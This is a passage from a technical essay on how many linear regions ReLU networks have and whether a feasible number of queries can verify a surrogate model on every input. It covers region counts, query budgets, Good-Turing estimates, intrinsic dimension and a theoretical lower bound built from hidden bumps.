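These counts cover an infinite plane, and most of the regions may be far from any digit. Hanin and Rolnick's standard setup initializes the biases with a standard deviation of 0.001. With the usual random starting weights for 784 inputs, a first-layer neuron's sum changes by about 0.07 per unit of distance along the plane. Its boundary therefore typically passes within about 0.02 of the origin, while a digit is several units away. When N lines nearly meet at a point, only about 2N of the regions between them extend far from it, and the rest are tiny pieces around it. The area around the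 digits would therefore contain far fewer than N²/2 regions at the start of training.

Hanin and Rolnick also tested whether a harder task would increase the number of linear regions. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST after replacing some of the labels with random ones, which a network can only memorize. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the count stayed close to the number of neurons, 96, and was slightly higher with more random labels. In a second experiment, similar networks were trained to memorize random labels for random points in a plane. The count started at about 4,600 and grew by at most a small factor, except in the hardest case, where training failed.

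### Task difficulty and training method

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random points and increased the number of points until networks with three layers of 32 neurons could no longer learn the labels. They counted every region that intersects the square where both inputs are between −1 and 1.

| Training points with random labels | Regions at the start | Regions after 10,000 epochs |
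|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 |

The number of regions rises with difficulty up to a point, then drops sharply. The drop coincides with a failure to fit the data. With roughly 2,300 weights and biases, the network is unlikely to be able to memorize 10,000 random labels, and training produces a much simpler function. Changing the optimizer and changing the initialization gave counts of 962 and 579 for 5,000 points, both still below the starting level. The drop was smaller with three inputs. After 100 epochs on 100,000 points, a network of the same size went from 12,657 regions to 6,163.

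Qi and colleagues limit their conclusion to small, controlled settings. Their starting counts also vary oddly little, differing by only 0 to 3 regions across five random seeds. In Gaines and Bi's experiments, by contrast, trained networks with two inputs and two to four layers of 16 neurons had standard deviations of 5 to 14%. Qi and colleagues' seeds may not have changed the starting weights, which would make the five runs less independent than they appear.

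In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained three-layer networks to copy functions of one input with a known number of linear pieces. In theory, a function with 16 pieces needs at least 5 neurons, but the smallest network that learned one to within 0.02 everywhere on a fine grid had 144 neurons. None of the networks learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces to that accuracy, although the largest had 192 neurons. The networks had enough capacity, but training did not find the weights.

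The number of regions also depends on the training method. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, which learn to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. All the networks for a dataset had the same main layers. On a plane through three MNIST images, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions, and its accuracy was 88%. Two label-free methods, SimCLR and SimSiam, produced networks with 4,297 regions (84% accuracy) and 3,653 regions (79% accuracy).

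Part of this gap reflects the difference in accuracy. At about 84% accuracy, a method that uses labels had roughly 7,200 regions, 1.7 times as many as SimCLR. More regions don't reliably go with better performance. MoCo, another label-free method, had twice as many regions as SimCLR and an accuracy of only 66%. On FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the classifier had 78,178 regions and SimCLR had 8,080, so the same method can produce very different counts on images of the same size.

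### What a count on a slice implies

A count on a plane can never exceed the count in the full space. Two inputs with different activation patterns lie in different activation regions, and because those regions are convex, each one meets the plane in a single piece. (A linear region need not be convex, so it can meet the plane in several pieces, and the guarantee does not carry over.)

The count on a plane is almost no guide to how much larger the full count is. In the one-layer network with 192 neurons, the boundaries appear on a generic plane as 192 lines. These lines divide the plane into 18,529 regions whether the network has 10 inputs or 784, although the full counts differ by a factor of more than 10^41. So the thousands of regions seen in a slice through an image network are mostly a result of the number of neurons and of looking at only two dimensions.

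The count in a limited window can also fall without the network becoming simpler everywhere, because boundaries can move out of the window. For 96 neurons and two inputs, the one-layer formula gives 4,657 regions over the whole plane, but Qi and colleagues found about 1,150 in their square before training, so most of the regions presumably lay outside it. When the count in the square later dropped to 68, the missing boundaries may have vanished or moved out of the square. The difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about inputs in the square.

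A slice may also be mostly inputs that never occur in practice. Most points on a plane through images of three digits are blends of those images, and some have pixel values below 0 or above 1.

### How regions relate to data

When a network has far more regions than there are data points, nearly all regions contain no data. The housing dataset has 20,640 records. Even if every record were in a different region, at most one region in 74 million would contain a record. In the experiment with 500 random points, at least 3,429 of the 3,929 regions contained no training point. Regions average many points only when there are far fewer regions than points. With 10,000 points and 68 regions, the average was 147 points per region.

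The regions that do contain data tend to have more neighbours than average. Gaines and Bi prove that the average over all regions is at most 2d neighbours for a network with d inputs, whatever its width and depth, and regions with data tended to exceed this limit. They repeated the count after each epoch for the MNIST network and saw the data gradually become surrounded by regions with many neighbours.

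They leave the cause open. Region size may be part of the cause, since a data point is more likely to fall in a large region, and large regions tend to have more faces. When random lines divide a plane, the cells have 4 sides on average, but the cell containing a point fixed in advance has about 4.9 on average.

It is less clear whether regions are denser around data than elsewhere. In both image classifiers, regions with data were more likely than others to extend forever in some direction. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its regions in the gaps between classes, where it needs a border, with the data outside them. In the housing network, which must fit a value at every point, data were more often in bounded regions. So the density near data probably depends on the task, and one can't assume that regions are densest where a network's inputs occur.

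### Do neighbouring regions compute nearly the same function?

Two neighbouring regions differ in whether one neuron is active, and their formulas differ only by what that neuron adds to the output. In the earlier example, crossing γ's boundary adds γ's formula, 3x₂ − 5, to the output, which is a large change in slope because the network has only three neurons, α, β and γ.

In a wider network, each neuron has less effect on the slope of the output. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, one output, and the usual random starting weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of connections into a neuron. Each neuron that is on contributes 4/n on average to the squared length of the slope. About half of the neurons are on, so the squared length averages 2. Crossing one boundary switches one neuron on or off, which changes the slope by about √(2/n) of its length, or 12.5%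 for 128 neurons and 1.4% for 10,000.

These changes point in unrelated directions, so crossing k boundaries changes the slope by about √(2k/n) times its length. After n/2 crossings, the change is as large as the slope. Neighbouring regions in a wide random network therefore have nearly the same formula, but regions far apart can have quite different ones.

Training could change this in either direction. Hanin and Rolnick prove that most activation regions generically have different slopes, but their result would hold even if the slopes differed by only one part in a million. The analysis cited in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* found many similar functions in trained networks.

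The linear formulas of two neighbouring regions agree on the face the regions share, and the difference between them grows in proportion to the distance from that face. If the slopes are similar and the regions are small, the difference stays small. A surrogate that uses one formula for a cluster of such regions can therefore be nearly right on all of them, even though it leaves out most of the boundaries.

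## What share of a network's behaviour can a feasible number of queries reach?

We can learn little from a region count until we compare it with the number of queries we can run. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs is a plausible size for classifying handwritten digits. One query to it takes 784 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 89,400 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 180,000 operations.

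### Query budgets

The table converts four budgets into numbers of queries to this network. An accelerator is a chip built for neural network arithmetic. The prices and speeds are assumed round numbers.

| Budget | Assumption | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 at a paid interface | a hundredth of a cent per query | 10^8 |
| One accelerator for a day | 10^14 operations per second | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| One accelerator for a year | the same | 1.8 × 10^16 |
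| 1,000 accelerators for a year | the same | 1.8 × 10^19 |

The hardware figures are generous because they leave out any time the chips spend waiting for data. For comparison, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) ran 2 × 10^9 random inputs through very small networks to count their regions.

### The share of regions

The network has at least 2^100 activation regions, or about 1.3 × 10^30, because its 100 first-layer neurons can be on or off in any combination. A year of queries on 1,000 accelerators therefore reaches at most one region in 72 billion, even if every query lands in a different region. A cluster a million times larger would reach one in 72,000. Each extra first-layer neuron doubles the minimum number of regions, so a thousandfold increase in queries makes up for only ten more neurons.

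The true count may be far above this minimum. A single layer of 200 neurons would have 2^200 regions, or about 1.6 × 10^60. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that dividing the same neurons equally among several layers always gives fewer regions if the network has at least as many inputs as neurons. So the count for two layers of 100 is somewhere between 10^30 and 10^60.

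With common random starting weights, the box of valid images almost certainly contains all 2^100 first-layer patterns. It contains them all if the 100 boundaries meet at a point strictly inside it. Suppose that the weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero. All the boundaries then pass through the all-black image, and if they share any point at which every pixel is above 0, scaling that point down brings it inside the box. Such a point is a positive solution to 100 equations in 784 unknowns. A theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962 implies that the chance that no such solution exists is below 10^-100. Training changes the weights and biases, so this guarantee does not automatically extend to trained networks.

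For smaller networks, a query budget can easily exceed the number of regions. The next table shows how long one accelerator would need to make as many queries as each network has regions, taking the network's size into account.

| Network | Activation regions | Time for one query per region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, four layers of 16 | 5.03 million on average | less than a millisecond |
| 8 inputs, one layer of 128 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 35 seconds |
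| 10 inputs, one layer of 192 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 8 days |
| 784 inputs, three layers of 64 | at least 1.8 × 10^19 | at least 690 years |
| 784 inputs, two layers of 100 | at least 1.3 × 10^30 | at least 72 trillion years |

Full coverage stops being possible at around the fourth row. A thousand accelerators could make 1.8 × 10^19 queries to that network in about eight months, but the network may have as many as 2^192 regions. For image-sized inputs, whether full coverage is possible depends mainly on the number of neurons. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* gives exact region counts for digit classifiers with 22 hidden neurons, which can have at most 2^22 activation patterns, or about 4.2 million.

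The second row is for the housing network. Gaines and Bi's search would take about 400 years to list its regions. Queries are much faster, but 35 seconds of random queries would not find all the regions, because they keep landing in the large ones.

Even for the network with the ring-shaped boundary, which has only 13 regions, it takes about 3,300 random queries to have a 95% chance of hitting every region at least once. This is because three of the regions are triangles with an area of 0.5 each, in a square with an area of 400.

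Xiong and colleagues used their 2 × 10^9 sampled inputs to find every region of one-layer convolutional networks that had at most 585 regions. They could confirm this because they had a formula for the total. They had no such formula for two-layer networks. For one with 4 inputs and 22 neurons, sampling found 4,822 regions, while their lower and upper bounds on the maximum were 4,680 and 819,115. They note that sampling may miss some regions.

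### The cost of learning one region's formula

Working out the formula in one region takes d + 1 suitably placed queries for a network with d inputs, or 785 here. The year on 1,000 accelerators is therefore enough to work out the formulas of 2.2 × 10^16 regions, compared with the 1.8 × 10^19 regions it could reach with one query each.

Some forms of access also provide the gradient, which lists how fast an output changes with each input. One value and one gradient determine the formula for one output in a region. Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as another query, so finding the formulas for all ten outputs takes the equivalent of about 11 queries. This is about 70 times fewer than with values alone, but the query budget still covers only about one region in 800 billion.

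Reaching a tiny share of the regions does not by itself rule out working out the formulas for the rest. The network's 89,610 weights and biases determine all of its 10^30 or more formulas, so the formulas are far from independent.

### The probability of landing in an unseen region

The Good-Turing estimate predicts how often future inputs will land in a region that no query has reached. It measures a share of probability rather than a share of regions, and it doesn't require knowing how many regions exist. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

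The calculation is simple:

1. Draw n inputs independently from the distribution of interest and note which region each one falls in.
2. Count the regions that contain exactly one of the inputs.
3. Divide this count by n. The result estimates the total probability of all regions that contain none of the inputs.

Suppose 1,000 queries land in 400 regions, and 250 of those regions contain just one query. The estimate is 250/1,000, so about 25% of future inputs should land in a region that no query has reached.

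To see why this works, let p be the probability that an input falls in a particular region. The chance that n − 1 queries all miss the region and the next input hits it is p(1 − p)^(n−1). The chance that exactly one of n queries hits it is n times as large, because the hit could come on any of the n queries. Summing over all regions shows that the expected number of regions hit exactly once, divided by n, equals the expected unseen probability after n − 1 queries. The unseen probability after n queries, which we want to estimate, is slightly smaller, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

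The true unseen probability also stays close to its average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound of e^(−ε²n) on the chance that this probability exceeds its average by ε or more. With 10,000 queries and ε = 0.03, that chance is at most about 1 in 8,000.

The same reasoning applies to regions that queries have reached only a few times. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, Good and Turing also estimated the probability that the next observation belongs to a type seen exactly k times. For regions, the probability that the next query lands in a region hit exactly k times is estimated by the share of past queries that landed in regions hit exactly k + 1 times. This matters when one hit is not enough, for example when working out a region's formula takes hundreds of values.

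Image classifiers can do very badly by this measure. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, trained many networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 and checked how often images shared an activation region. Their "redundancy ratio", (n − m)/n for n images in m regions, was almost zero for all but narrow networks, on both training and test images. If the ratio is 1%, at least 98% of the images are alone in their regions, and the Good-Turing estimate is that at least 98% of new images would fall in regions that no earlier image had reached.

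The test images are the better evidence, because the estimate assumes that the network does not depend on the sample. He et al. also found a ratio close to zero on MNIST before training, so a network does not need training to place images in separate regions. But in the narrowest MNIST networks, nearly all images shared regions, and a modest sample would have reached the regions that hold nearly all of the probability.

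When no two images share a region, the estimate is 100%, and the sample also gives evidence of a minimum number of regions that the data occupy. With K regions, shared regions are least likely when all K are equally likely, and the chance of finding none among n images is then about e^(−n²/2K). For 10,000 images, this chance is below 5% unless K is at least 17 million. A test set of 10,000 images with no shared regions would therefore be strong evidence that the data occupy at least 17 million regions. It would not set an upper limit, so the true number could be vastly larger.

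Someone who sees only the network's outputs usually can't calculate any of this, because the outputs don't show which region an input is in. Access to gradients helps, since inputs in the same region have the same gradient and inputs in different regions generically have different ones. A surrogate can still be accurate in the unseen regions when the Good-Turing estimate is high, because neighbouring regions can have very similar formulas.

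### Volume in 784 dimensions

If the queries are uniformly random points in the box, the Good-Turing estimate instead gives the share of volume in unseen regions. This share is easy to misread in many dimensions because of concentration of measure, the tendency of volume, distances and the values of smooth functions to cluster tightly around what is typical.

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. Shrinking the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 0.99 once for every dimension. In 2 dimensions, this leaves 98% of the volume. In 784 dimensions, it leaves 0.99^784, or about 0.04%, so 99.96% of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius. The box of 784-pixel images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is similar. If images are drawn uniformly at random from this box, only about one in 7.6 million has all of its pixels between 0.01 and 0.99.

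Distances between random images also cluster around one value. If two images have pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between matching pixels averages 1/6. The squared distance between the images therefore averages 784/6 = 130.7, and the typical distance is 11.4. Few pairs are much closer or farther apart, because the variation across 784 pixels largely averages out.

Now suppose someone has queried 10^12 random images. How close is the nearest of them to a typical new random image?

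- Measured from one typical image, the squared distance to a random image has a mean of 130.7 and a variance of about 784/30, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1.
- A normal distribution falls about 7 standard deviations below its mean once in 10^12 draws.
- The smallest squared distance is therefore about 130.7 − 7.03 × 5.1 = 94.7, and the nearest queried image is about 9.7 away.

The nearest of a trillion queries is only 15% closer than a query picked at random. With the full budget of 1.8 × 10^19 queries, the nearest would be at a distance of about 9.2. The normal approximation probably slightly underestimates both distances, because squared distances have a thinner lower tail than a normal distribution.

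Suppose each query were enough to check the surrogate on every image within a distance of 1 of the queried image, which is far enough to change every pixel at once by about 3.6% of its range. A ball of that radius has a volume of about 10^-653. The balls around all 1.8 × 10^19 queries would together cover at most about 10^-634 of the box.

This calculation ignores how far a region extends beyond the query, and in some networks random points share regions. He and colleagues tested trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 40, 50 or 60 neurons on random points from a ball of radius 1 centred on the all-black image. More than 80% of the points were redundant by their measure, so fewer than 20% could have been alone in a region. By the Good-Turing estimate, the regions the sample missed therefore made up less than 20% of the ball's volume. In the same networks, nearly every image of a real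 digit was in a region of its own.

He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data but leaves distant regions large. Another possible explanation is that their random points share regions because they are all too close to the all-black image to switch many neurons. The researchers describe the random points as comparable in scale to the digits, but nearly all of the points have a length close to 1, whereas an MNIST digit has a length of about 9. The points' pixel values are typically only about 0.036 above or below zero. Between such points, a first-layer neuron's weighted sum varies by only about 1/28 of the length of its weight vector, so a neuron whose bias is more than about a tenth of the weight vector's length would hardly ever switch.

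### Why a constant can score well on noise

Concentration also applies to outputs. A network that outputs the average brightness of an image can return anything from 0, for an all-black image, to 1, for an all-white one. On random noise, its output is almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A surrogate that always outputs 0.5 has an average error of about 0.008 on noise, but its worst error over the box is 0.5, about 60 times larger.

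The same thing happens with more complicated functions, as long as they don't change too steeply. If a network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the Poincaré inequality implies that the standard deviation of its output over uniformly random images is at most L/π, or about 0.32 × L, in any number of dimensions. Two random images are about 11.4 apart, so the limit on steepness alone would allow their outputs to differ by up to about 11.4 × L. The spread is much smaller because changing one pixel has only a limited effect, and the effects of hundreds of independent pixels mostly cancel.

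Checking a surrogate on random noise can make a useless surrogate look good. If a classifier assigns nearly all noise to the same class, a surrogate that always outputs that class will agree with it on nearly all the noise. Adding more noise images does not help, because they test the same narrow range of outputs. R² would reveal the problem, but average error and label agreement would not.

Trained networks can also give nearly constant predictions on inputs less artificial than noise. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on data that increasingly differed from their training data, such as blurred photographs or sketches of objects the networks had seen only in photographs. They measured the difference by training a small model to tell the new data from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this,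 the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. That constant was often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input, such as the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern held for eight datasets, several kinds of network and three ways of training them.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals there than familiar ones, partly because the signals lined up less well with the weights. The biases, which do not depend on the input, then accounted for most of the output. A constant surrogate could therefore also have a low average error on a test set of unusual images.

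But these are averages over datasets, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to make a network fail. The pattern also cannot continue indefinitely for a ReLU network. A straight line through the input space eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the output is affine, so it grows without limit unless its slope along the line is exactly zero. Pixel limits prevent this for images, but inputs such as prices or sensor readings may have no such limits.

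### Does it help that real data have fewer dimensions?

One objection is that a surrogate doesn't need to match the network on random noise. Photographs and digits fill only a tiny part of the box, and many researchers believe they lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe a position on that surface. If it is low, the relevant part of the input space may be small enough to test.

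Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. If the images lie on a surface with m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^m. Doubling r gives 4 times as many neighbours in 2 dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 10. The larger m is, the more nearly equal the distances to an image's nearest neighbours are, so m can be estimated from those distances. Depending on how many neighbours they used, from 3 to 20, they obtained 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each.

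They also found evidence that this number matters for learning. They used an image generator to make pictures of two dog breeds with a known limit on the number of variables, and trained classifiers to tell the breeds apart. With more variables, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the pictures, which adds pixels but no new variables, had little or no effect. This supports the reply for average accuracy on similar images.

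The estimates themselves are disputed, though. A newer method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. If one adds a tiny amount of noise to an image, the model's correction points back towards the surface on which the data lie. Repeating this shows how many independent directions lead off the surface, and the rest run along it. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that it was more accurate than established estimators, especially for surfaces with many dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this method gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and later work found that the nearest-neighbour estimates were severely too low.

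Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, compared eight older methods. For images of the digit 1, six of the methods gave between 8 and 15 dimensions. One that fits flat surfaces to small groups of neighbouring images gave 85, which they consider an error, probably due to the large number of pixels. The last method, in its original form, often gave results close to the number of pixels. They consider 8 to 11 the likely range. But in their tests on artificial data with up to 20 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour method that Pope and colleagues used increasingly underestimated the true number.

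In the main test of their method, Pope and colleagues used generated images with at most 10 variables and got estimates of about 10. This shows that the method can work for images, but it doesn't rule out an estimate of 13 for a surface with 100 dimensions.

The disagreement greatly affects how many queries are needed. The next table applies several estimates of MNIST's dimension to the network with two layers of 100 neurons. The second column shows the factor by which the number of data points must grow to halve the typical distance to the nearest one. The third shows how many first-layer patterns occur on a flat slice of that dimension. The slice has at least that many activation regions.

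| Dimensions | Extra points needed to halve the distance | Minimum number of regions on a slice | Time for one query per region, one accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 times | 1.7 × 10^10 | 31 seconds |
| 13 | 8,192 times | 8.3 × 10^15 | 170 days |
| 66 | 7 × 10^19 times | 1.3 × 10^30 | 72 trillion years |
| 152 | 6 × 10^45 times | 1.3 × 10^30 | 72 trillion years |

If the lowest estimate is right, querying each of these patterns once would take half a minute. The low dimension of the data hardly reduces this minimum if the diffusion estimates are right, because 66 dimensions are already enough for nearly all combinations of 100 neurons. The real number of regions could be quite different, since the data cover a limited, curved surface rather than an infinite flat slice. A slice also doesn't show how the second layer divides these regions further.

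A tester would also need enough suitable inputs. MNIST contains 70,000 images, far fewer than 10^16. An image generator can produce more, but then the test covers generated digits, which may differ from the digits that people write.

A low dimension helps only with inputs close to the surface, and ordinary disturbances push inputs away from it. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel of a 784-pixel image moves the image by about 1.4. On average, only 13/784, or 1.7%, of the squared length of that movement is along a 13-dimensional surface, and the rest is away from it. Pope and colleagues used this effect to raise the intrinsic dimension of a dataset of real images, by adding noise with a chosen number of dimensions.

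Noise also makes the dimension harder to determine. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that it raised the estimates of all eight methods, and that more data didn't solve the problem. Noise hides the surface over small distances, and the surface's curvature distorts the estimate over large ones. Some researchers therefore estimate an "effective dimension" that depends on the chosen scale. Shrinking the images doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) still reports an intrinsic dimension of about 40 out of 144 for images of clothing shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels.

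Low intrinsic dimension is therefore a good reason to expect that tests on realistic images provide some evidence about behaviour on other realistic images. It does not support the claim that a surrogate matches a network on every possible image, or on images an attacker chooses.

### Language models

The region counts and the rule of d + 1 values per formula do not apply to most language models, because most are not piecewise linear. They usually use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the prompt, and their normalization layers divide by such quantities.

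For a language model, one can count prompts instead. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, prompts of 20 tokens.

Each query also takes more computation. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations per token, so a 20-token prompt takes about 4 × 10^11 operations. In a year, the 1,000 accelerators could process about 8 × 10^12 such prompts, which is less than one in 10^81 of all possible 20-token prompts. They could run all 2.5 billion two-token prompts in about 17 minutes, but all three-token prompts would take more than two years, so exhaustive testing of this model is limited to prompts of about three tokens.

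A language model's prompts are discrete, with no volume between them. One query is enough to establish what the model does at one step for one prompt, if the probabilities of all possible next tokens are recorded. But no formula extends that result to a similar prompt, and adding or removing a single word, such as "not", can reverse the answer.

The Good-Turing estimate still applies, because it only requires categories. If each distinct prompt is its own category, almost every prompt will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. With broader categories, such as topics, it may be low. A low estimate shows that few future prompts will be about a new topic, but not that the model behaves the same way on all prompts about a familiar one.

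Most of the 10^94 prompts are meaningless strings of tokens, much as most points in the pixel box are noise. A surrogate might match a language model well on such strings for the same reason that a constant can match an image classifier on noise. A little evidence suggests that language models also drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. For one of their eight datasets, Kang and colleagues gave Amazon reviews to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify them. Its predictions moved towards a constant as the reviews became less like its training data.

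## Can any choice of queries guarantee accuracy on every input?

Random queries miss most regions of a large network. Berner and colleagues prove that even a tester who chooses queries strategically cannot guarantee a small error on every input for all ReLU networks of a given size, unless the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of input variables. This includes strategies that use early outputs to choose later queries.

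### The lower bound

Their Theorem 1.1 concerns a whole class of networks. It uses these symbols:

- d is the number of inputs, each of which lies between 0 and 1.
- L is the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the inputs. It must be at least 3.
- Each hidden layer has up to 3d neurons.
- c is the largest absolute value that any weight or bias may have.
- m is the number of queries.
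- ε is the error that the method must guarantee. For every network in the class, the returned function may differ from the network by at most ε, even on the worst input.

Any method that meets this requirement needs

m ≥ (Ω/(32d))^d × (1/ε)^d, where Ω = c^L × (3d)^(L−1)/48.

(The theorem also covers other limits on the weights, such as a limit on the sum of their squares, with a different Ω.)

This applies to any method, even one that chooses queries at random or based on earlier outputs and has unlimited computing time. For a randomized method, m is the average number of queries and ε is the expected error.

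Berner and colleagues give an example with 15 inputs, 7 layers, coefficients up to 2 and an error of at most 1/1024. Ω/(32d) is then about 46 million. Multiplying by 1,024 gives 4.7 × 10^10, whose 15th power is about 10^160. By comparison, 1,000 accelerators could make about 10^19 queries to a small digit classifier in a year.

### How a network can hide a bump

The proof relies on networks that output zero almost everywhere but have a narrow bump somewhere. Its main idea takes five steps.

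1. Build a bump around a point y. For each input xᵢ, three first-layer neurons output max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ + r), max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ) and max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ − r). The first plus the third minus twice the second is a tent, which rises from 0 to a height of r at xᵢ = yᵢ and falls back to 0. A second-layer neuron adds the d tents, subtracts (d − 1)r and applies the ReLU rule. Its output is r at y, and zero wherever any input differs from its value at y by r or more.
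2. Make the bump taller. A layer can hold 3d copies of the bump, and the next layer can add them all with weight c. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the height by up to 3dc, which is why Ω grows exponentially with the number of layers.
3. Divide the box of inputs into a grid of cells, each just large enough for one bump.
4. Run the method on a network that outputs zero everywhere. Its m queries fall inside at most m cells.
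5. Put a bump in an empty cell and run the method again. It gets zero for every query, just as before, so it makes the same choices and returns the same function. At the peak of the bump, that function can't be close to both zero and the bump's height. On one of the two networks, its error is at least half the height.

Choosing the queries at random does not remove this limit. If there are at least twice as many cells as queries, the queries miss a bump in a randomly chosen cell at least half the time. Berner and colleagues also point out that querying derivatives does not help. The network is flat around every query outside the bump, so its gradient there is also zero.

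With 10 input dimensions and five cells per axis, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 cells, and a million queries leave at least 89% of them empty. With 784 input dimensions, even two cells per axis give 2^784 cells, or about 10^236.

Queries that don't form a grid also leave empty space. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show that, for any N queries, a random point has at least a 50% chance of differing from each of them by more than N^(−1/d)/4 in at least one input. This is because the cubes extending that distance from each query fill at most half of the box. For 784 pixels and 1.8 × 10^19 queries, the distance is 0.24, almost a quarter of a pixel's full range.

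The same argument applies to checking a surrogate. Suppose a surrogate matches a network on every query. Adding a bump to the network in a cell that contains no queries produces a second, slightly larger network with the same outputs on every query. The surrogate must be wrong by at least half the bump's height on one of the two networks.

### Does the result depend on huge outputs?

The bumps in the example with 15 inputs do not need large outputs. This matters because the class includes networks whose outputs exceed 10^13, and an error limit of 1/1024 may seem unfairly strict for outputs that large. The second layer can hold 45 copies of a bump of height r, and the five remaining layers can each multiply the height by 90, for a total factor of 90^5, or 5.9 × 10^9. A bump of height 1 therefore needs an r of only 1.7 × 10^-10. About 3 billion such bumps fit along each axis, and about 10^142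 fit in the box. Even if the tester knows that all outputs lie between 0 and 1, a non-random method must query every one of these cells to guarantee an error below 1/2.

The amplification by 90 depends on extreme weights, since every weight in a layer must be 2. The usual random starting weights for a layer of 45 neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.2 and mixed signs, so their effects largely cancel.

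### Average error is much easier to control

A bump that ruins uniform fidelity has almost no effect on average fidelity. With 10 inputs and five cells per axis, the bump built in step 1 is nonzero on only about 3 × 10^-14 of the box, because it is zero on most of its cell. A surrogate that always outputs zero has an average error of about 3 × 10^-15 times the bump's height.

Berner and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to achieve a given average error grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which the average error of ReLU networks falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Quadrupling the samples therefore halves the error, whatever the number of inputs.

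Grohs and colleagues connect the two cases by studying errors that give extra weight to large deviations. They raise the deviation at each input to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average error, and as p grows it approaches the worst error. For functions that ReLU networks of growing size approximate well, they prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than m^−(1/p + 1/d). With 784 inputs, halving the guaranteed error in the long run takes at least

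- about 2 times as many queries for the average error (p = 1),
- about 4 times as many for the root mean square error (p = 2), and
- 2^784, or about 10^236, times as many for the worst error.

Grohs and colleagues leave open whether the 1/d in the exponent is necessary. For many inputs it hardly matters unless p is very large.

### How many queries are enough?

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound. A network with limited weights can only be so steep, so a tester can query a fine enough grid and use the output at the nearest grid point everywhere else. For the class in the theorem, about

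(d × c^L × (3d)^(L−1)/ε)^d

queries are enough. In the example with 15 inputs, this is about 10^243, compared with the lower bound of 10^160. The gap is enormous, but both bounds grow in proportion to (1/ε)^d, so halving the error multiplies either one by 2^15 = 32,768.

A cleverer arrangement of the queries would not change this growth. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that a uniform grid is essentially optimal for related classes of functions.

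### Spikes in trained networks

Berner and colleagues then measured the worst error in practice. They carried out 8,640 training runs with 1 or 3 inputs and 100 to 100,000 samples. The worst error stayed well above the average error because the trained networks had spikes between the samples.

These experiments do not test the theorem. With one input, 100,000 evenly spaced samples leave gaps of only 0.00001, and with three inputs they allow a grid of 46 points per axis. A method designed to control the worst error could do well with so many samples unless the target was very steep. The spikes therefore show a weakness of ordinary training, which adds to the limit that applies to every method.

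*SUPN* (2025) describes similar spikes in networks and other models fitted to step functions. The spikes appeared near the jumps, between training grid points, and raised the maximum error but barely affected the root mean square error. Step functions are an especially hard case because no continuous model can match a jump exactly. A ReLU network has no jumps, but it can be nearly as steep.

### What prior knowledge can change

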